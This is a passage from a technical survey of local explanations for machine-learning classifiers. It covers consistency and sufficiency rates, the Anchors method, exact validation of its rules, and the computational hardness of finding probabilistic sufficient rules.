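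The number of values per feature is a better explanation than the "larger size and dimensionality" of car, which they suggest may be the cause. All three datasets have six features, but in car three of them have three values and three have four, so a rule with two literals matches at least 108 instances. A random sample of 90% of the data has less than a one in 50,000 chance of including all 108, and a 95% sample has less than a one in 200 chance. A rule that leaves out three yes/no features matches only eight instances, and a 90% sample has almost an even chance of including them all. The share of necessary and relevant features identified on car rose much more gradually, because a few well-placed instances can be enough to identify one.

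Adding random instances is an inefficient way to shorten the rule for a particular instance. In the six-instance example, one query on (0,1,0) either makes {f1 = 0} a consensus rule or refutes it. Mencía and colleagues expect sampling around the explained instance to work better and leave designing such a strategy to future work. Such sampling would reduce queries on irrelevant instances, but certifying a rule that leaves out 20 yes/no features would still take more than a million matching instances.

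### Whether such long rules explain anything

A rule that fixes 34 of the 36 features of a chess position is close to a copy of the position. It adds only that the other two features can't change the classifier's output, in any combination, while those 34 stay the same. This is certain, but a user can't learn from it which of the 34 features mattered.

Mencía and colleagues accept that consensus rules can be long and call their size "the necessary price to be paid for the guarantees they bring". They want to use these rules to check shorter explanations, not to replace them, for instance by requiring that a short rule contain all the necessary features.

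This check can expose a false rule with a single query. If an explainer gave only {E = 1} as the reason for Susan's admission, querying the classifier with a low grade average would show that GPA is necessary and the rule is therefore false. But a rule can pass the check and still be false. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cem all vote yes and a motion passes by majority. Changing any one vote leaves the result the same, so no feature is necessary. The rule "Ann voted yes" therefore passes the check, although the motion would have failed if Bob and Cem had voted no.

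The counting test can confirm a rule, but rarely a short one. To confirm the antelope's rule {milk = 1}, the sample would have to contain all 98,304 combinations of the other zoo features, each classed as a mammal, but the dataset has only 59 rows. The test will therefore neither confirm nor refute most short rules from a realistic sample. Mencía and colleagues mention relaxing Monotonicity to a probabilistic requirement, which would allow shorter rules but give a weaker guarantee.

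## Consistency and sufficiency measured as rates

A yes-or-no test of sufficiency rejects both a rule with one exception in a million matching instances and a rule that is wrong half the time. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) distinguishes such cases by replacing the test with probabilities. The paper aims to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately explanations reflect what the classifier does, and leaves aside whether people understand them.

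### Two rates

Their explainer returns exactly one explanation $e(x)$ for each instance $x$. The explanation can be any property of the instance, not just a set of literals. In their example, a classifier identifies the biome in a landscape photograph, and the explainer gives "contains a zebra" as the explanation for the answer "savannah".

Consistency means that if the explainer gives two photographs the same explanation, such as "contains a zebra", the classifier should put both in the same class. Sufficiency means that if "contains a zebra" explains why one photograph was classified as "savannah", the classifier should put every photograph with a zebra in that class, even those for which the explainer says something else, such as "contains a baobab tree".

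Suppose a photograph shows a zebra in a rainforest, and the classifier labels it "rainforest" with the explanation "contains a toucan". The photograph lowers the sufficiency of "contains a zebra" as an explanation for "savannah", because it contains a zebra but isn't classified as savannah. It doesn't affect the consistency of "contains a zebra", because that wasn't the explanation given for this photograph.

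To turn these properties into rates, we need a probability distribution $\mu$ over instances, which describes how often each one arises in practice. The local rates for an instance $x$ are

$$m^c(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big(\kappa(x') = \kappa(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\big) \qquad \text{(consistency)}$$

$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big(\kappa(x') = \kappa(x) \mid x' \text{ matches } e(x)\big) \qquad \text{(sufficiency)}$$

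The global rates $m^c$ and $m^s$ average the local rates over instances drawn from $\mu$. Sufficiency makes sense only if we can tell whether an explanation applies to an instance without knowing the instance's class.

The college classifier shows that an explainer can be perfectly consistent without being perfectly sufficient. Suppose all sixteen applicants are equally likely, and an explainer gives {E = 1} to the seven who get Admit, {E = 0} to the eight who failed the exam, and the whole instance to the one who passed but got Deny. Its consistency is 1, since applicants with the same explanation always have the same class. But {E = 1} matches eight applicants, of whom only seven got Admit, so the local sufficiency is 7/8 for each admitted applicant. It is 1 for the other nine, which gives a global sufficiency of about 0.95.

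Consistency can also be lower than sufficiency. If the explainer gives {E = 1} only to Susan and to the applicant who passed but got Deny, Susan's consistency drops to 1/2 while her sufficiency stays at 7/8.

The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists the 2022 work under "Sufficiency", but the measure the review describes is consistency, because it compares instances with equivalent or similar explanations.

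### Rates of exactly 1

If every instance has positive probability, the local sufficiency of $x$ is 1 exactly when $e(x)$ is a sufficient rule. Any matching instance of another class would lower the rate below 1. A sufficient rule has no exceptions, so its rate is 1 under any distribution. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) states that a threshold of 1 recovers the logical definition, which is true if every instance has positive probability.

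Without that condition, a rate of 1 is a weaker guarantee. No real animal both gives milk and has feathers, so under a distribution of real animals, {milk = 1} can have a sufficiency of 1 even if the classifier would call a feathered, milk-giving animal a bird. If $\mu$ gives equal weight to the instances in a sample and none to the rest, a rate of 1 means that the explanation is a sample rule. The Validity axiom therefore requires a sufficiency of 1 on the sample.

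An explainer that gives every instance a sufficient rule also has a consistency of 1, since instances with the same sufficient rule always have the same class. But perfect consistency doesn't imply Coherence. An explainer that gives {milk = 1} for every mammal and {feathers = 1} for every bird is perfectly consistent on both groups, but it violates Coherence because the two rules don't clash.

### Trees, anchors, SHAP and LIME

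One way to explain a classifier is to fit a decision tree to its outputs and explain each instance by the tests on its path through the tree. Every instance ends in exactly one leaf, so it matches the explanation for that leaf and no other. The instances that match an explanation are then the same as the instances that get it, and the two rates coincide:

$$m^c = m^s = 1 - \sum_{\text{leaves } L} \mu(L)\, G(L),$$

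where $G(L)$, the Gini index, is the probability that two instances drawn at random from the leaf have different classes.

Consistency is the success rate of somebody who sees only the explanation and guesses the class at random, in proportion to how common each class is among instances with that explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues say that it measures how accurately a decision tree captures the classifier, which is only roughly right. If 90% of the instances in a leaf have one class and 10% another, the leaf's consistency is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, but a tree that always answers with the more common class is right 90% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the random guesser's error is never smaller than that of the best possible guesser and at most twice as large. In this example the errors are 0.18 and 0.10.

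The same formula gives a lower limit. With two classes, $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ is never below 1/2, so global consistency can't be either.

The Anchors method looks for rules, called anchors, that hold for most matching instances. An anchor's precision is the probability that a matching instance has the same class as the instance explained. Local sufficiency is defined the same way, so global sufficiency is the average precision of the anchors. Precision doesn't determine consistency, because consistency also depends on which matching instances get the anchor as their explanation.

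SHAP gives each feature a number for its contribution to the classifier's score. These numbers add up to the instance's score minus a constant that is the same for every instance. Two instances with identical numbers therefore have the same score and the same class, which is why Dasgupta and colleagues credit SHAP with perfect consistency. This argument works if the score determines the class, as it does with two classes and a threshold. With more classes, two instances can have the same score for one class but differ on which class scores highest, so the explanation would have to cover the scores of all the classes. Sufficiency is hard to define for SHAP because a list of contributions isn't a condition that other instances can match.

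LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the classifier's outputs near the instance. Dasgupta and colleagues show that it can give the same explanation for instances of different classes. In their example, the class depends on whether two numerical features have the same sign, so (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) have different classes. Near each of them, the first feature keeps its sign, so only the sign of the second decides whether a neighbour has the same class as the instance. LIME gives both instances the same explanation, in which the second feature has an importance of 0.44 in favour of the predicted class and the first has none.

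Gradients, which measure how fast the score changes with each feature, fail more clearly. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so every instance gets the same explanation regardless of its class.

### Estimating the rates

If nobody knows how an explainer works, its rates have to come from a sample $x_1, \dots, x_n$ drawn from $\mu$. For consistency, let $N_R$ be the number of sampled instances that get the explanation $R$. For sufficiency, let it be the number that match $R$. In both cases $N_{R,c}$ counts those with class $c$. The estimator is

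$$\widehat{M} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big(N_{e(x_i)} > 1\big)\, \frac{N_{e(x_i),\,\kappa(x_i)} - 1}{N_{e(x_i)} - 1}.$$

For each instance, it computes the share of the other sampled instances in the same group that have the same class. An instance with no others in its group counts as 0.

This zero makes the estimate too low on average. Suppose an explanation applies to one instance in a thousand and the sample has a thousand instances. An instance with this explanation has a 37% chance of being alone in its group, so on average it contributes only 63% of the true rate. *DISCRET* (2024) uses both rates to judge explanations of estimated treatment effects and wrongly calls the estimator unbiased.

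Dasgupta and colleagues bound the mean squared error by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{M} - m)^2\big] \;\leq\; \frac{4}{n} + \Big(\sum_R p(R)\, e^{-(n-1)\,q(R)}\Big)^2.$$

Here $m$ is the true rate, $p(R)$ is the probability that an instance gets $R$, and $q(R)$ is the probability that it belongs to the group of $R$. For the consistency rate, $p(R)$ and $q(R)$ are equal. The term $4/n$ bounds the variance, and the term in brackets bounds the bias.

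The bound holds for consistency but not always for sufficiency. The proof assumes that replacing one sampled instance changes the estimate by at most $4/n$. That is true if each instance belongs to one group, but an instance can match many rules. Suppose there are very many yes/no features, and the explainer gives the rule {f_i = 1} to the instance whose only 1 is on $f_i$. Another instance, $z$, has a 1 on every feature, so it matches all these rules. Let all these instances have the same class, let $z$ have probability 1/100, and let the others share the remaining probability equally. The true sufficiency is 1. In a sample of 100, the estimate is close to 1 if $z$ is present. If $z$ is absent, which happens 37% of the time, hardly any rule matches a second instance and the estimate is close to 0. The mean squared error is therefore about 0.37, which exceeds the bound of 0.18.

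The required sample size isn't affected by this mistake. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, if the explainer uses $k$ different explanations, the mean squared error is at most $\epsilon$ as soon as

$$n \;\geq\; k \cdot \frac{12}{\epsilon} \log \frac{3}{\epsilon}.$$

This also holds for sufficiency. For either rate, the mean squared error between each instance's term in the estimator and the true rate of its explanation is below $3k/n$, which is enough.

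The formula requires far more data than the estimator usually needs. For 2,048 explanations and a typical error of 0.1, so $\epsilon = 0.01$, it requires about 14 million instances. Dasgupta and colleagues tested the estimator on decision trees used as both classifier and explanation, so both true rates were 1. They trained six trees, with 64 to 2,048 leaves, on the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 records of people in the United States, each labeled by whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The estimate was accurate with very few records for the smallest tree and reached 0.9 after 4,300 records for the largest.

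### Two anchors for one farmer

One Adult record describes a married man of 38 with a high-school education, who works 50 hours a week in farming or fishing. The classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, correctly predicts that he earns at most $50,000. Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors on this record with two settings of its precision threshold and counted the test records that got or matched each rule:

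| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | education level at most 9 | education level at most 9, no capital gain, census weight at most 116,736 |
| Records with this explanation | 2,364 | 53 |
| ... of which in the same class | 2,364 | 53 |
| Estimated local consistency | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Records that match the rule | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| ... of which in the same class | 7,049 | 1,655 |
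| Estimated local sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Consistency doesn't distinguish between the rules. The short rule has 389 exceptions among the records that match it, but consistency doesn't count them because Anchors gave all of those records other explanations. Sufficiency does count them, so the stricter rule, which has 35 exceptions, scores better.

The increase from 0.95 to 0.98 requires two extra conditions, which exclude more than three quarters of the matching records. One of the new conditions concerns the census weight, the number of people in the population that the record represents. It is hard to see why this weight should be a reason for a low income, but the rates don't measure whether a condition is a sensible reason. The rates also need to be compared with a baseline. About three quarters of the people in the dataset earn at most $50,000, so even a rule with no conditions would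 have a sufficiency of roughly 0.75 for this record.

Over all the records, a higher threshold raised the estimated sufficiency of Anchors but lowered its estimated consistency, partly because it produced more explanations that occurred only once. The two estimates can therefore rank the same two settings in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the same problem for other measures of faithfulness and concludes that the choice of measure partly determines which explanation ranks best. One of its measures is also called sufficiency, but lower scores on that measure are better.

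### Highlighted words and rounded numbers

In another experiment from 2022, Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model to classify film reviews as positive or negative and compared four explanation methods that highlight words. Top Coefficient highlights the word with the largest weight in the model. First Word and All Words don't use the model. The scores are averages over five samples of 1,000 reviews.

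| Explainer | Consistency | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| First Word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All Words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The paper defines uniqueness as the fraction of reviews whose explanation was unique. This can't be right, because if half the reviews had an explanation that no other review had, Top Coefficient's consistency could be at most 0.5. The figure must be the number of distinct explanations divided by the number of reviews.

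The first three explainers rank as expected, but their estimates are too low. With two classes, the true consistency is at least 0.5, so First Word's 0.37 partly reflects how often a first word occurred only once. The error is largest for All Words, which gives the whole review as its explanation. The whole review guarantees the class, so both true rates are 1, but both estimates are 0 because no two reviews were the same.

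SHAP has this problem with almost any data, since its numbers have many decimals and hardly ever repeat. Its estimated consistency was between 0 and 0.03 across six datasets, although the true value should be 1. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore rounded the numbers or kept only their signs. Rounding to one decimal raised the estimate to 0.95 on Adult but left it at 0 on a chess dataset, where keeping only the signs gave 0.33. They advise trying several methods. But rounded SHAP is a different explainer, and the proof of perfect consistency doesn't apply to it, because two instances with the same rounded numbers can have different scores. If the rounding is too coarse, nearly all instances get the same explanation. This seems to have happened to LIME on the chess data, where rounding to one decimal left almost no variety in the explanations and gave a consistency of 0.11.

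### The same explainer on different populations

Both rates depend on $\mu$, so an explainer can be faithful for one population but not another. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials. Ignoring them may be reasonable in North America but not in Australia.

They tested this by dividing the Adult test records into two populations. Each low earner went into the first with probability 0.75, and each high earner with probability 0.25. About 90% of the first population were low earners, and the second was almost balanced. The consistency of all four explainers they tried differed between the populations. Anchors was the most consistent in the first, at 0.934, and rounded SHAP in the second, at 0.885. They conclude that nobody should deploy an explainer without checking it on the population it will serve.

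Part of the difference comes from the mix of classes rather than the explanations. If the classifier's outputs split the same way as the true incomes, an explainer that gives everyone the same explanation would have a consistency of about $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ in the first population and 0.5 in the second. Relative to these baselines, 0.885 is a better result than 0.934. Comparing explainers within one population is safer than comparing one explainer's scores across populations.

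### Explainers that no sample can check

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that for some explainers no estimator can work. In one example, infinitely many instances are split evenly between two classes, and the distribution never produces the same instance twice. One explainer gives every instance a different explanation. Another divides the instances into pairs with different classes and gives both members of a pair the same explanation. If an explanation applies only to the instances that get it, both rates are 1 for the first explainer and 1/2 for the second. But with probability 1, a finite sample will contain no complete pair, so an auditor who sees only the sample will see no repeated explanations from either explainer.

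Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, extend this to explanations that apply to a region around the instance, such as an anchor's box of values. They describe the 2022 work as limited to instances with identical explanations. That is true of consistency, but sufficiency already covers everything inside an anchor's box. They measure the share of instances whose explanation is wrong on more than a chosen fraction of its region. They prefer this to an average, which can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

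Let $\lambda$ be the probability of the smallest region that the explainer uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs roughly $1/\lambda$ instances, and that about this many are enough if the permitted errors are fixed. This is because the auditor has to see other instances in an explanation's region to check it. A rule that fixes 20 independent, evenly divided yes/no features matches about one instance in a million, so checking it takes millions of instances. They conclude that in high dimensions, users who pool their decisions and explanations can never audit the provider, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

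Even being able to query the classifier would help a great deal with rules. The auditor could keep the rule's literals fixed, fill in the other features at random and see which classes the classifier assigns. Estimating one local rate to within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ matching instances, however rare they are in the population. But the random values have to follow $\mu$, which is difficult if the features depend on one another.

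### Brevity

Neither rate rewards a short explanation. The trivial explainer, which repeats the whole instance, has a true rate of 1 for both. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg similarly note that a region containing a single instance has no errors but is worthless as an explanation.

Brevity matters only insofar as it makes an explainer easier to check from a sample. An explainer is easy to check if it uses few explanations and each covers many instances, a property Dasgupta and colleagues call compression. Compression is different from having few literals in each explanation. First Word never highlights more than one word, but still produced about 390 different explanations for 1,000 reviews. A decision tree with 64 leaves may have long paths, but it was the easiest case to check in the experiments.

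Bassan and colleagues also require brevity: they look for a set of features that reaches a chosen rate but would fall below it if any were removed. This is harder for rates than for sufficient rules, because adding a true literal can lower the rate. For Susan, {E = 1} has a sufficiency of 7/8, but {E = 1, F = 1} has only 3/4, since one of the four first-time applicants who passed the exam got Deny. The single pass that found a minimal rule for Greg relied on this never happening. For rates below 1, finding such a set for one instance is NP-hard even if the classifier is a decision tree.

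The difficulty disappears if the explainer must use the same features for every instance and only the average rate matters. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature then never lowers the average. For the college, the exam alone gives 0.89, and the exam together with first-time status gives 0.91. Adding a feature splits each group of applicants into smaller ones, which on average are at least as uniform. A single pass therefore works again. If the distribution is that of a fixed dataset, the pass takes polynomial time for any model that is quick to evaluate. The global sufficiency of 2022 doesn't have this property, because it lets the explainer choose different features for different people. Lengthening only Susan's explanation from {E = 1} to {E = 1, F = 1} lowers her rate and leaves the others unchanged, so the average falls.

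### What a high rate rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation tells us anything about a classifier's other outputs beyond what the prediction alone tells us. They prove that an anchor with a precision strictly between 0 and 1 adds nothing if we know only that the classifier is a decision tree on numerical features, with no limit on its depth. For any finite number of other instances picked at random, every combination of classes that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it. A deep enough tree can put each of these instances in its own tiny leaf, give it any class, and adjust the rest of the anchor's box to reach the stated precision. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative because it fixes the class everywhere in its box. Lower precisions also become informative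 if we know a limit on the tree's depth.

SHAP is also uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, despite its perfect consistency. Consistency only compares instances that have the same explanation, and with SHAP hardly any do. An explainer that only repeats the predicted class is perfectly consistent as well, and Günther and colleagues call its explanations "perfectly faithful" but useless.

Günther and colleagues' result about anchors is a weaker objection to sufficiency than it seems, because they count only certain conclusions and leave probabilistic ones to future work. If a rule has a sufficiency of 0.98, a randomly chosen person who matches it gets the stated class with probability 0.98, however deep the tree is. The farmer's stricter rule is therefore good grounds for predicting the class of a random person who matches it, but it doesn't guarantee his neighbour's class, because the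 neighbour may be one of the 35 exceptions.

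## Anchors and other rules that are only mostly right

Anchors is the best-known program for finding rules that hold for most matching inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) designed it for black boxes, so it only needs to query the classifier. Other researchers have since compared its rules with exact calculations and proved how hard it is to find the best rule of this kind.

### How Anchors finds a rule

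To judge whether a rule $R$ explains an instance $x$, Anchors generates random variations of $x$ that match $R$. For data in a table, it keeps the values named in the rule and takes the rest from a row of a validation dataset. For text, it keeps the words in the rule and replaces the others with random words of the same part of speech, preferring similar ones. For images, it keeps some patches and superimposes another picture on the rest. These variations come from what Ribeiro and colleagues call the perturbation distribution, $D$. They define the precision and the coverage of a rule as

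$$\text{prec}(R) = \Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid R)}\big(\kappa(z) = \kappa(x)\big), \qquad \text{cov}(R) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\big(R \subseteq z\big).$$

In *Anchors* (2018), a rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold $\tau$, which is set to 0.95. The method can only estimate precision from samples, so it requires 95% confidence that a rule meets the threshold. Among the anchors, it looks for the one with the greatest coverage. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes an earlier form of the method that looks for the shortest anchor instead. *MAnchors* (2025), which reuses old rules to speed up the search, keeps the 2018 objective of greatest coverage.

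The search builds rules from the bottom up:

1. Start with the empty rule, which matches everything.
2. Extend each rule kept so far by one more literal of $x$, in every possible way.
3. Estimate which ten of the extended rules are the most precise, and keep those.
4. Check which of the ten meet the threshold, and remember the anchor with the greatest coverage.
5. Return to step 2, but skip any rule whose coverage is no greater than that of the best anchor so far. Stop when no candidates remain.

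Adding a literal can only reduce coverage, so the rules skipped in step 5 could never lead to a better anchor. A search that keeps a fixed number of candidates per round is called a beam search. Keeping only one candidate would be faster, but the search could never undo a bad early choice.

In step 3, estimating every candidate rule's precision accurately would waste queries on poor rules. Anchors therefore treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine. A play draws one variation that matches the rule and scores 1 if the classifier gives that variation the class of $x$, and 0 otherwise. To find the single best rule, the algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision. It repeatedly plays the rule with the highest average score and the other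 rule with the highest upper limit. It stops when that upper limit is at most 0.1 above the lower limit of the rule with the highest average. With 95% confidence, the rule with the highest average is then at most 0.1 less precise than the best candidate. The version that picks ten rules works similarly.

Take Susan, the first-time applicant with a high grade average and no work experience, and suppose that all sixteen applicants are equally likely. These are the true precisions of the candidates if the search keeps one rule per round:

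| Round | Candidates and their precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | {E = 1} 0.875; {GPA = 1} 0.5; {F = 1} 0.375; {W = 0} 0.375 |
| 2 | {E = 1, GPA = 1} 1; {E = 1, F = 1} 0.75; {E = 1, W = 0} 0.75 |

With $\tau = 0.95$, the search finds {E = 1, GPA = 1}, Susan's only minimal sufficient rule. With $\tau = 0.85$, it finds {E = 1}, which has twice the coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on three datasets about income, loans and reoffending, with three types of model for each. On test records not used to find the rules, average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, and coverage was between 1.1% and 28.6%. For boosted trees on the reoffending data, a single anchor covered 4.8% of the records on average, but ten anchors chosen to cover as many records as possible together covered about half.

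Instances close to the boundary between two classes get long rules. In one case the model predicted a 57% chance that a man earned more than $50,000, and his anchor fixed nine of his twelve features. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that such a rule shows little except that the decision was close.

They also admit that two anchors for different classes can match the same instance, which violates Coherence. They consider this unlikely because anchors are precise, and a short calculation supports them. If $R$ and $S$ explain different classes, every instance that matches both is an exception to at least one of them. If both rules have a precision of at least $\tau$ on the same population, then

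$$\Pr(R \subseteq z \text{ and } S \subseteq z) \;\leq\; (1 - \tau)\,\big(\Pr(R \subseteq z) + \Pr(S \subseteq z)\big).$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and two rules that each cover 10% of the population, at most 1% of the population matches both.

### Checking the rules exactly

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues compared Anchors' estimates of precision with counts over the feature space. They used small binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1, because a Boolean formula can describe such a network exactly. They combined this formula with one for the rule and used a program to estimate how many solutions the result had. The rule's precision is the number of matching inputs that the network puts in the class the rule predicts, divided by the number of all matching inputs. This measure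 weights every combination of feature values equally.

They did this for 300 inputs from each dataset. They also repeated the count using only inputs near the explained instance, meaning those that differ from it in at most half of the features outside the rule. Ignatiev, in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (2020), gives the average precisions:

| Dataset | Estimated by Anchors | Counted over all inputs | Counted near the instance |
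|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Loans (Lending) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Reoffending (Recidivism) | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The counting program guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true value, with 80% confidence. Narodytska and colleagues rely on earlier tests in which its typical error was about 4%.

They conclude that Anchors' estimates are "unrealistically high" for several datasets. The comparison doesn't quite show this, because the two columns measure precision under different distributions. Anchors fills in the missing features from real records, while the count gives a 20-year-old widowed executive the same weight as a common kind of person. At the college, {E = 1} has a precision of 7/8 for Admit if all applicants are equally likely. If only one in a hundred of those who pass the exam is a first-time applicant with no work experience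 and low grades, the precision is 0.99. Each figure is correct for its own distribution. The experiment shows that Anchors' precision doesn't carry over to unusual inputs, but not that its estimates are wrong for the inputs it samples.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, applied a stricter test, which a rule fails if it has even one exception anywhere in the feature space. They trained boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, with 50 trees per class. For every distinct record in five datasets, they used a solver to look for an input that matched Anchors' rule but that the model put in a different class. They tried to shorten the rules that had no such exception, and repaired the others by computing a minimal sufficient rule that kept as much of the original as a simple procedure allowed.

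| Dataset | Features | Rules with an exception | No exception but redundant | Minimal sufficient | Average length, Anchors | Average length, minimal sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 9 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 11 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
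| German (credit risk) | 21 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite these experiments for their figure of 99.7% for explanations that also fit another class. Anchors allows 5% exceptions by design, so a high failure rate is unsurprising. Making the rules exact also makes them longer. On the German data, the average rule grows from about two conditions to nine.

The same test found exceptions to between 61% and 94% of LIME's explanations on the four datasets other than Lending, and Ignatiev's 2020 summary reports 60% to 86% for SHAP. LIME's results look better than Anchors' on most datasets, but the test favored LIME. LIME requires the user to set the number of features, and Ignatiev and colleagues set it to the length of a minimal sufficient rule they had already computed. Anchors determines the length of its own rules, which were usually shorter.

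Some rules have worse faults than a rare exception. For a small model of the zoo data, Anchors produced the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins" to explain why a pit viper was classified as a reptile. A toad in the same dataset matches this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The model consists of seven trees with one test each, and none of them tests for hair or teeth, so half of the rule concerns features that can't affect the output. The repaired rule is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail". The reptile tree tests for venom, but this rule guarantees the reptile class even for an animal that isn't venomous, because every other class then scores even lower.

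Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, checked rules without a formula for the model. They kept the features in each rule fixed and used a search program to change the other features until the class changed. Any such input is a definite exception to the rule, but the search can miss exceptions, so the method can only underestimate the number of false rules. They used decision trees for two datasets and neural networks for two others, and explained 10,000 instances from each dataset except the largest, from which they explained 100. The search found exceptions to about 87% of Anchors' rules.

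They also report that Anchors' rules usually had three or four redundant conditions, whereas Ignatiev and colleagues classed hardly any as redundant. Part of the difference probably comes from how each group counted. Ignatiev and colleagues looked for redundancy only in rules without exceptions. In Geng and colleagues' rules, every condition is a one-sided inequality, so "age is 38" counts as two conditions, and often only one of them matters.

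Their most informative experiment used 1,000 artificial classifiers, each defined by a single rule, so the right explanation was known in advance. When the hidden rule had six conditions, only 7.8% of Anchors' rules were free of exceptions. Geng and colleagues' own method recovered the hidden rule every time. It uses each exception it finds to improve the rule. The exception must differ from the explained instance in some feature the rule doesn't mention, so any sufficient rule that extends the current one must add a condition on such a feature to exclude the exception.

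### Guaranteeing a probability

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, defined approximate rules without reference to samples. Every feature has two values, and every instance counts equally. In the terminology of Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, a rule $R \subseteq x$ is $\delta$-sufficient if

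$$\frac{|\{z : R \subseteq z,\ \kappa(z) = \kappa(x)\}|}{|\{z : R \subseteq z\}|} \;\geq\; \delta.$$

A $\delta$-sufficient rule with $\delta = 1$ is an ordinary sufficient rule. The usual aim is to find the shortest $\delta$-sufficient rule. Under these assumptions, a rule with $k$ literals covers $2^{-k}$ of the feature space, so the shortest rule also has the greatest coverage, which is the goal of Anchors.

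Minimality becomes more complicated when $\delta$ is below 1. Consider a classifier with two features that gives class 1 if "not a, or b" is true, so that only the instance with a = 1 and b = 0 gets class 0. The rules for the instance (1,1) have these precisions:

| Rule | Matching instances | In class 1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| {a = 1} | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| {b = 1} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
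| {a = 1, b = 1} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $\delta = 0.95$, the only minimal rule is {b = 1}. With $\delta = 0.7$, the only minimal rule is the empty rule, which already reaches 0.75 and is part of every other rule. So {b = 1} still guarantees the class but is no longer minimal. Whenever a class fills at least a share $\delta$ of the feature space, the empty rule is the only minimal explanation for every instance of the class, which violates Explainability.

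As with Susan's rules, adding a true literal can lower the precision, here from 0.75 to 0.5, so the usual single pass no longer works. In an example from Arenas and colleagues, there are three features, and the classifier gives class 0 to the three instances with exactly two 1s and class 1 to the other five. For (1,1,1), the whole instance has precision 1. Dropping any one literal leaves two matching instances, one of each class, so the precision falls to 0.5, but the empty rule has a precision of 5/8. With $\delta = 0.6$, the single pass can't drop any literal and returns the whole instance, even though dropping all three at once works. An Irreducibility axiom that forbids dropping any one literal is therefore equivalent to one that forbids dropping any number of them when $\delta = 1$, but not at lower thresholds.

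Finding the shortest rule combines two hard tasks, choosing the features and measuring the resulting rule's precision. Wäldchen and colleagues study classifiers given as Boolean circuits, which can represent neural networks. They prove that deciding whether a $\delta$-sufficient rule of a given length exists is NP^PP-complete when $1/2 \le \delta < 1$. The NP part corresponds to choosing the features, and the PP part corresponds to checking, by counting, whether enough of the matching instances have the right class.

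Sampling makes the counting easy if borderline cases don't matter. About 2,400 queries are enough to tell a precision of at least 0.95 from one of at most 0.90 with 95% confidence, however many features there are. Choosing the features is still hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a rule within a factor of $n^{1-\alpha}$ of the shortest length, where $n$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is any positive constant. A rule that uses every feature is at most $n$ times too long, so no fast algorithm can guarantee much better than that.

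Decision trees remove the counting problem. A rule's precision is the share of matching instances that reach a leaf of the right class. Each leaf whose path doesn't clash with the rule receives a share of $2^{-j}$, where $j$ is the number of tests on the path that the rule doesn't settle, so adding up the shares for leaves of the right class gives the precision. Yet Arenas and colleagues prove that finding a shortest $\delta$-sufficient rule for a tree is intractable for every fixed $\delta$ above 0, unless P = NP. Finding a minimal one is also intractable if $\delta$ is part of the input, although it is easy for $\delta = 1$. This confirmed a conjecture by Izza and colleagues. The proof relies on the hardness of deciding whether some set of literals can be dropped from a rule without lowering its precision.

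Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, shows that even very rough answers are out of reach in the worst case. Let $\varepsilon$ be any positive constant. Assuming that a standard logic problem, satisfiability, has no nearly polynomial algorithm, no fast algorithm can tell these two situations apart for a tree with $n$ features:

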